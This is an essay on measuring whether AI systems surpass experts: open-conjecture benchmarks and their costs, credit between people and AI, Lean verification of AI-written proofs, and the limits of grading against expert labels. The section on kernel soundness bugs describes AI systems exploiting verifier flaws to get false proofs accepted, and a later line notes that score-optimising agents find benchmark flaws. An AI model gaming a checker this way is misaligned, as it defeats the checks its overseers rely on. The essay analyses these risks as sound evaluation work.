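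Bloom admits the selection is personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so one new insight might solve several. Three of the 68 conjectures come from one problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to paint a plane so that points exactly one unit apart never match. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture, so a system that found the answer could score three points with one discovery.

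Each system gets one attempt per conjecture and must prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. It can use up to 72 hours and $300 of computing. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so the models could not have learned one in training.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

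Two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model with a true rate of 4% would still score zero about 6% of the time. But repeated attempts suggest that the gap between the models is real. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them, each time for less than $300, whereas the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the ten solutions contain six distinct arguments, which would mean the model didn't just happen to find one trick.

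The score also depends on OpenAI's prices. Epoch AI didn't know what GPT-6 Astra would cost, so it used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The model therefore had nearly twice the intended budget, and it disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1931, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because it cost more than the $300 limit. If OpenAI had charged half as much, the same computation would have counted and the score would have been 4%.

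Epoch AI then made further attempts, many with larger budgets. In total, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, including two that it solved in only one of three attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. The cheapest successful attempts at the five cost $1,586 in total, or about $300 per conjecture, so counting only those attempts would greatly understate the cost of a solution.

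The 3% probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because the model had to write each proof in Lean as well as find it. The natural-language solution to the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Mathlib didn't yet contain. In this test, a system could find a similar argument and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

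The number of solved problems has grown quickly since. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 (25%) as solved, with or without AI, but the solvers had no common budget or limit on attempts. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

### Is 9% better than 3%?

OpenAI's October release had a success rate of 9.3% (372 of roughly 4,000 problems), or 5.9% if only the 234 or so full solutions count. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%. The later problems may have been harder, so the drop doesn't mean the systems got worse.

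The success rate of an earlier system, AlphaProof Nexus, depended on which problems it was given. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that it solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (8.9%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that some of the 353 were parts or variants of the same problem, and that the nine successes unambiguously settled only four problems.

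The table also gives a rough cost per solved problem, counting failed attempts. I assume that each AlphaProof Nexus attempt cost $300 and that failed attempts in OpenAI's release cost the same $100 to $1,000 as successful ones.

| Run | Attempted | Solved | Success rate | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | about $12,000 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | about $3,400 |
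| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | about $10,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% | about $44,000 |
| OpenAI's release, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| OpenAI's release, full solutions | about 4,000 | 234 | 5.9% | $1,700 to $17,000 |

OpenAI's October model and GPT-6 Astra worked on different problems, and Bloom chose his 68 for their difficulty, so the table doesn't show that the October model is two or three times as good. OpenAI's total also includes special cases, which earn no credit on FrontierMath Erdős, and FrontierMath Erdős accepts only proofs in Lean. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Counting only those would give a rate of about 4%.

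The amount of computing differed too. OpenAI's results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, but OpenAI says the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The release therefore partly addresses Tao's complaints about failures and cost, but does much less to address his complaint about human guidance.

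### Why 3% can be stronger evidence than 90%

Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in June, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), and 0% on FrontierMath Erdős. The 88% is weaker evidence than GPT-6 Astra's 3% that a system has surpassed the experts, even though the score is far higher.

A failure means something different on each test. If the answer key is right, every FrontierMath problem that Fable 5 missed is one that some mathematician could solve. Nobody had settled the 66 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra failed to settle, so those failures don't put it behind anyone. On the two it did settle, it outperformed everyone who had tried them.

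Suppose one system is slightly below the expert frontier and another is slightly above it. Both might score 90% on problems with known answers, so that score would barely help us tell them apart. Now suppose the weaker system has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 68 open problems, and the stronger system has a 3% chance. The weaker system would solve two or more about 0.2% of the time and the stronger one about 61% of the time, so that result is roughly 280 times as likely from the stronger system.

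A good objection to this argument is that a list of open problems leaves out everything people have solved, so it favours any newcomer with different strengths. Suppose a field has 1,000 problems, of which mathematicians have solved 600. A machine can solve 280 of those 600 and 12 of the other 400. It scores 3% on the open problems, but it is behind the mathematicians on 320 problems and ahead on only 12.

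Scores on solved problems therefore still help show what a system can't do. On its own, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's October batch, which suggests it has fewer gaps than the imaginary machine.

### What would the best mathematicians score?

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems have recently become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". The evidence includes dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved within a few months. The post also points out that mathematics, unlike Go, is cumulative. A Go program that won 3% of its games against professionals would be a weak player, but a system that proves 3% of important conjectures adds permanently to what people know.

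Calling this superhuman assumes that the best people would do worse under the same conditions. Nobody has given specialists the 68 conjectures and 72 hours for each, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose a typical conjecture on the list has been open for 50 years, mathematicians have a 2% chance of solving it in the next year, and they spend a total of two person-years of full-time work on it each year. Each person-year then has about a 1% chance of producing a solution.

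Seventy-two hours is nine working days, or about 4% of a working year. One specialist would therefore have a 0.04% chance of solving each conjecture in that time, and could expect to solve about 0.03 of the 68. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The specialist's chance would have to be about 70 times higher than estimated to match that.

A larger group would solve more conjectures. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) puts the US academic mathematics research community at roughly 8,000 people. If they split the 68 conjectures among themselves for nine days, about 118 people would work on each one, for a total of 4.7 person-years per conjecture. On the same assumptions, they would solve about three. Research doesn't divide up that neatly, but the calculation suggests it might take thousands of mathematicians to match a run that cost about $20,000.

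These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a specialist who had already spent years on one conjecture would have a better chance than average. But the $300 limit would restrict people much more than the 72 hours, since it pays for perhaps a day of a mathematician's time. Most mathematicians would also struggle to write a long proof in Lean in nine days. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems very likely to be superhuman at this task under these conditions. With unlimited time, the comparison is much less clear, because at 2% a year mathematicians would solve nearly two thirds of the list within 50 years.

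### Who solved it?

The claim that AI is superhuman at open problems also depends on the AI deserving the credit. djbinder's count includes both problems that AI solved alone and problems that people solved using AI, and the two can be very hard to separate.

Another Epoch AI test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. A solution to each is something that a computer program can check, such as a matrix or an algorithm. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that even the least notable problems must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on each. Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody solves it, so it doesn't publish percentage scores. It also guesses that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable in the required form, often because the requested object may not exist. By that estimate, a system that solved 10 of the 50 would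 have solved 22–33% of the solvable ones.

One problem asked for a polynomial whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M23. A team working with AI solved it. On 11 August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because it credited AI only when AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas. One team member had said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another said people had clearly made some of the most important decisions.

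The next day Epoch AI marked a different problem as solved by AI. The problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A researcher from Anthropic had reported the solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI called its decision provisional and said it would revise the decision if the people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas.

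Epoch AI put two collaborations between people and AI in opposite columns within two days. The AI may well have contributed more to the matrix than to the polynomial. But Epoch AI relies heavily on what the authors say, and an AI company has a commercial reason to give its own model generous credit.

On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It applied the label to several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in any analysis with only two categories. Under its previous policy, it would have counted them as human solutions. A plot of AI's successes over time could therefore show a jump in September caused entirely by the policy change.

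In March Epoch AI also removed a problem that had an AI-generated solution, because it had decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right. It may have been right, but problems tend to look easier once somebody has solved them, so it is safer to judge their importance beforehand, as Bloom did. In June it stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website, which makes success rates harder to work out.

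It is more useful to ask what the mathematicians and the AI could each have done alone than to ask who deserves the credit. Mathematicians had tried these problems without AI and failed. To find out whether the AI needed their help, somebody would have to rerun the same model without it, using a version trained before the solution appeared. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions in the FrontierMath Erdős run already meet that standard, because nobody guided the model while it worked.

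## How is a proof checked before any expert has understood it?

FrontierMath Erdős accepts solutions only in Lean, so Epoch AI could count a conjecture as settled before any mathematician had read the proof. The same method settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The day after Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's 17-million-line proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although nobody could have read more than a tiny part of the proof.

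### What the kernel does

Mathematicians have always relied on results they haven't checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can verify everything. A proof assistant greatly reduces how much a reader has to trust, but some trust is still needed.

Suppose a proof uses the fact that 6 is even, and the rule that if n is even then n² is even, to conclude that 36 is even. To check this step, a program puts 6 in place of n and confirms that the rule's condition is now exactly the fact already proved. The check doesn't depend on why the result matters or where the argument is going. Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, does little more than repeat this kind of check for each step.

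In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe a design in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs, and they consider it a natural fit for AI. An AI system can guess wildly, because a wrong guess fails the check. Someone who accepts a long proof because it passed still has to trust the kernel, a few axioms such as the axiom of choice, and the formal statement of the theorem, but not the proof's author.

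### Four questions to ask about a Lean proof

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a post on his blog, Xena, listing four questions people should ask before they believe an AI-written Lean proof.

**Is the formal statement right?** Buzzard gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at first glance. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

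That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 onwards, the whole numbers up to n with an odd number of prime factors are at least as numerous as those with an even number. The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257, where the even group leads by one. Somebody might write it in Lean as "the odd count minus the even count is at least 0". But when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns 0 instead of going negative, so this statement is true whatever the two counts are. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, and a careless reader would think that Pólya had been right.

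Only people who understand the subject can rule out such mistakes, and they may have a lot to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against errors that would make the classification false, such as leaving a group off the list, but not against errors like the one in the Pólya example.

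One check is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all the files and build the complete proof. This can require a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

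Lean lets users define new notation, so a line that appears to state the Riemann hypothesis could mean something else. A tool called Comparator guards against this by using two files, one containing only the statement and the other containing the supposed proof. According to the tool's documentation on Lean's package site, a successful run guarantees that the statement in the second file matches the one in the first, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the kernel is correct.

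**Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Lean has had at least one *soundness bug*, a flaw that can let a false proof through. Such bugs matter more for AI-written proofs because a mathematician would have to find one by accident, whereas a system that has learned to get proofs accepted by any means might find one by trial and error. Terence Tao told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation*, that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it. The remedy is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Their errors aren't fully independent, since they all implement the same logic, but a proof that exploits a programming error in one is unlikely to pass the others.

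Some people who work on these tools still expect a failure. The forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw could be in the statement or in Lean itself.

### How the Riemann proof passed

| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
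|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that it does |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

It was unusually easy to check that the formal statement was the right one. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. The definition also excludes the point 1, where the function is infinite. Since the definition predated the proof, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the task easier.

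*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a further test. Robin's inequality is a classical statement about the sum of a number's divisors. It doesn't mention the zeta function, but it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof to derive the inequality in Lean. This should have been impossible if Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been accidentally trivial.

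Two of the independent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent. These proofs address the worry that the flaw is in Lean's logic itself rather than in one program.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks on his university's servers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems they rest on. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an Anthropic product helped to check a proof by an Anthropic employee. I don't think this matters much, because the kernels determine whether the proof passes, the scripts are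 public, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran his own checks.

The certification came slightly early in one respect. According to Maier, the kernel stages of the official Comparator run were still going on the morning of 22 November, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run. But other kernels had already accepted the whole proof, so the communities had good reason to be confident.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator the next day, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it, so trusting the theorems no longer required trusting the longer proof.

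### When referees had to read everything

Checking a major proof usually takes months (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and sometimes the traditional method fails. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. He had reduced the question about infinitely many arrangements to a finite but huge set of calculations, including about 100,000 optimisation problems for a computer. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

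*Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but couldn't check all the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales was dissatisfied with 99% and had already started a project to write a formal proof, which he and about twenty collaborators finished in August 2014.

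The referees had understood most of the argument when they judged themselves 99% certain of it. The formal check gave more certainty about the theorem, and the people who ran it did not need to understand the argument, although Hales's team had needed to understand a great deal to write the formal proof. AI systems now do much of that writing. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, compared with 11 years for Hales's project.

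| Theorem | Proof announced | Formal proof | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 2005 | 29 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (corrected proof) | 1994 | 2026 | 32 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 16 years |
| Unit distance counterexample | May 2026 | June 2026 | About a month |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | November 2026 | None |

The date for Fermat's Last Theorem is the date of the corrected proof. Andrew Wiles presented his first version to applause in 1993, but a reviewer then found a serious gap that took another year to fix.

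Formal proofs are very long partly because they have to spell out background that a paper can assume its readers know. The 18-page unit distance counterexample needed about 67,000 lines of Lean per page, and the figure for Fermat's Last Theorem is about 100,000 per page. Most of those lines prove older mathematics that specialists already know, so a high line count doesn't by itself show that an argument is hard to follow.

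### A correct theorem with a wrong proof on paper

AI companies often publish a paper together with Lean code, but the code may not verify the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a proof that used the correct factorisation. The proof compiled, so Lean had confirmed the theorem even though the argument on paper was still wrong.

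Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, but the closest result in the Lean code uses five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different series. The researchers don't claim that the paper's version is wrong, or dispute that the Lean code proves its final theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use that lemma elsewhere can't cite the Lean code as a guarantee, so someone still has to referee the paper in the usual way.

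Translating mathematical text faithfully into Lean is, in general, provably harder than any problem a computer can solve. This means that no program can handle every possible ambiguous text, but a careful person or program can still translate a particular lemma correctly.

Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

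Authors have since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error. All three were among the about 400 papers, out of 722, that had no Lean code, so the known failure rate in that group is under 1%. This low rate includes only errors that somebody has noticed, and few people have the time to read 400 research papers closely.

AI can also help find errors in informal proofs. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft for months before its release, whereas readers using AI needed only hours to find problems. Finding none would have been encouraging, but it wouldn't have certified the proof as a kernel does.

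### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

The Lean check established that the Riemann hypothesis is true without explaining why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People do know roughly what kind of argument it is. According to Alpöge's note, it descends from a method of Sergei Stepanov, who used it to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. The analogue comes down to showing that such an equation can't have too many solutions. Stepanov built a polynomial for which every solution is a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions.

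Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a tenfold zero. As Maier explains, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. But Alpöge, the argument's human author, admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of it.

The most detailed attempt to explain the argument is a working draft that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three companies' AI tools. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. A reader can see how the last part of the argument works but has to rely on the Lean code for much of the rest.

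In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, meaning how well people understand them. The proof that flows without friction or external force can break down comes first, because it has a paper that people can read. The equivalent result for the Navier–Stokes equations comes second, because its paper needs more work but the strategy is clear. A computer finds a flow that almost repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes last. All three have proofs in Lean, so they are almost equally certain even though people understand some better than others.

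Knowing only that a theorem is true is useful. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop the assumption. But to extend the proof to functions it doesn't cover, or to use its ideas on another problem, a person or an AI system has to understand how it works. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something people can't understand shouldn't count as a proof. This seems to be mainly a dispute about the word "proof". Even if they are right, the Lean code still establishes that the zeros are on the line, which nobody had been able to do until November.

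### Is a long gap a sign that the system has passed the experts?

A long gap between verifying a proof and understanding it has more ordinary causes than an AI system surpassing the best number theorists. Still, a system could eventually find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they can verify but can't explain because it is beyond their understanding.

One reason a proof can be hard to understand is bad writing. This proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, a factor of over 200, without any change to the theorems. A line isn't a fixed unit, and the more readable edition has 300,000 of them, but even that is a reduction of more than 50 times. Landymore reports that Alpöge said he had made the proof long on purpose, because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. Much of the difficulty in the first few days therefore came from the way he and Claude had written the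 proof.

Human mathematics also has such gaps. Buzzard told Live Science that in some papers with twenty authors, each author understands their own part and nobody understands the whole. Fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, there is still no proof that a person can check without a computer, because there are too many cases, not because any idea is too deep for people.

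A system can also surpass the experts without leaving such a gap between checking a result and understanding it. Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was easy to check, and Tao had largely explained it by the next day. The length of the gap can't measure how far ahead a system is, because this result would then hardly count.

OpenAI's release included a proof that *Landau–Siegel zeros* don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of functions related to the zeta function, and they would have made primes behave strangely. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians have competed since October to simplify the proof. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version in conversation with GPT-6 Astra, and by 5 November Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate,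 had a three-page version. He says the proof became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary methods.

Granville's generation had not managed to find the Landau–Siegel proof, but an undergraduate could work with it a month after it was found. So far, these arguments usually seem to be much harder to find than to follow once somebody has written them well.

Better evidence would be a gap in understanding that remained after serious efforts to close it. If specialists had a short, carefully written version of the Riemann proof and still couldn't explain it after several years, bad writing would no longer be a plausible explanation. By early December 2026, the proof had been public for two weeks and the shorter version for less than that, whereas Hales's referees had four years to review his proof.

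AI help will make even that test hard to interpret. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the simplified Landau–Siegel proofs, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. If experts catch up this way, a short gap may show that the systems explain their proofs well, but it doesn't show that the experts could have understood them unaided.

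## How can it be detected where there is no contest and no mechanical check?

Most expert work has no opponent to beat and no proof that a program can check. A doctor who reads a scan, for example, gives an opinion, and researchers usually test an AI system at the same job by measuring how often it agrees with doctors. David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this method stops working once the system is better than the experts.

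His example is chess in 1970, when the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Suppose testers had asked grandmasters to grade the programs' moves instead of letting the programs play. The grades would have ranked the programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s, though, the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won, and about ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Testers could not have seen this from the grades, because a program that found a move too deep for the graders would have lost marks.

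### How a better system gets a lower score

Manheim also imagines an AI system that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. The doctors have labelled the scan healthy, so the system's correct answer is marked wrong.

Suppose a hospital tests AI systems on 1,000 scans, of which experts have labeled 900 correctly. They labeled the other 100 cancer-free, but those scans show early cancers that no doctor can see yet. A system that reads every scan correctly scores 90%, because the test counts those 100 detections as errors, while a system that copies the experts' labels scores 100%.

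More generally, let q be the share of labels that are right and a the share of the system's answers that are right. On a yes-or-no question, the system matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the experts' mistakes, then

score = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

The table uses labels that are right 90% of the time.

| System | Share of answers that are right | Score against the labels |
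|---|---|---|
| Weak, with unrelated mistakes | 60% | 58% |
| Fairly good, with unrelated mistakes | 80% | 74% |
| As good as the experts, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Copies the experts, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |
| Makes half of the experts' mistakes and no others | 95% | 95% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |

The scores rank the first three systems correctly, which is why grading would have worked for so long in chess, but they put the last three in the wrong order. A system trained on experts' labels probably starts out nearly copying the experts, so its score could fall as it learned to avoid their mistakes.

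As a system improves, it is also right in more of its disagreements with the labels. The weak system in the table is right in only 14% of them, a system as good as the experts in half, and one that is 99% accurate in 92%. Testers who have seen the experts win nearly every dispute for years have good reason to keep siding with them, and they get no signal when they should stop.

A system that scores 90% on this test could have a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on who is right about the 100 disputed scans. The errors have the same effect as those in FrontierMath's answer key, but here the experts can't find them by looking again.

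### Waiting for the outcome

Some disagreements between an AI system and human experts can be resolved by waiting. Manheim points out that when only the system sees cancer in a group of patients, doctors will be able to diagnose it in some of them a year later, but he doubts that anyone would go back and check.

Checking needn't take much work, because only the disputed cases need it. If the doctors and the system disagree about 20 patients and the system is right about 15 of them, that is fairly strong evidence that the system is better. A system only as good as the doctors would do that well just 2% of the time.

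The harder problem is getting an unbiased outcome. Doctors usually order more tests only for patients they already suspect are ill, so nobody may ever confirm a cancer that only the system saw. If doctors do act on its warning and treat the patient in time, the illness may never develop, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Testers can partly avoid both problems by running the system on scans from several years ago and comparing its answers with what has happened to those patients since.

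Old records don't help with treatment. Manheim considers a system that recommends a drug doctors believe is wrong for the patient. The doctors refuse to prescribe it, so nobody finds out what effect it would have had. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the system's choice or the doctors' would show this, but doctors would first have to agree to give a treatment they think is harmful.

An outcome can also hide how large a system's advantage is. Manheim considers driverless cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

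In AI research, *TasteVal* measures outcomes directly. Experts and AI systems direct experiments to raise a measurable score, and the test compares how much computing time each needs to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours on a processor and a system needs 20, the system has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Claude Fable 5.1's multiplier was about 1.7, but its interval included 1, so it may not have been ahead of the best expert.

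No expert's opinion affects these scores, so they are much better evidence than agreement with experts would be. But every task needs a score that can improve within 40 hours of computing. *TasteVal* deliberately uses tasks with quick feedback, which a lot of research lacks.

Anthropic used measured results for a similar reason when it had AI agents look for ways to reduce failures such as deception in small AI models. It judged each method by its score on a benchmark, so that the result would not depend on a person's mistaken judgement. However, each agent tried to raise its score over many rounds, which is also an effective way to find flaws in a benchmark.

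Biologists can supply outcomes that no AI system has seen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test built from 21 unpublished experimental results that seven academics provided. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. This is a good design, but 21 results are too few to show much. A system that was right about 15 of them could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 89%. Comparing the system with experts would also require predictions from scientists in the same fields who had not seen the results.

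### Looking for contradictions

Some mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must put the team's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

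One test of this idea used the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board makes no difference to the game, so Leela's rating should stay the same. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%), the rating changed by more than 0.5. In another position, from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, but it put them at 0% after the move it had recommended, which was a blunder that gave White a chance to force checkmate.

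When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many positions before answering, its failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

Leela was far stronger than any grandmaster despite its contradictions, so a few contradictions don't show that a system is worse than the experts. Nor does a lack of them show that it is better, because a system can be consistent and still wrong, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees.

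Contradictions can put an upper limit on a system's accuracy. Suppose a system answers many pairs of yes-or-no questions, where the two questions in each pair must have the same answer. If it contradicts itself on 10% of the pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so it is right on at most 95% of the questions. If other evidence shows that experts are right on 97% of the same questions, the system hasn't surpassed them. Passing these checks can't establish a minimum accuracy, though, because a system can give the same wrong answer to both questions in a pair.

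A later paper by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measures a system's contradictions by how much money someone could make betting against them. If a system gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a gambler can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka and his colleagues found that systems with fewer contradictions also tended to make more accurate forecasts, so consistency is a useful sign of accuracy before the outcome is known. Nobody yet knows whether this holds for systems that are much better than human forecasters.

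Agreement between several answers from the same system is weaker evidence, because the answers may share a mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to such correlated errors the less it depends on independent evidence. Training a system to agree with itself may also make it more consistent without making it more accurate.

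### Can weaker judges manage with help?

Judges may be able to assess answers they could not have found themselves if other AI systems point out the flaws. In a *debate*, two systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

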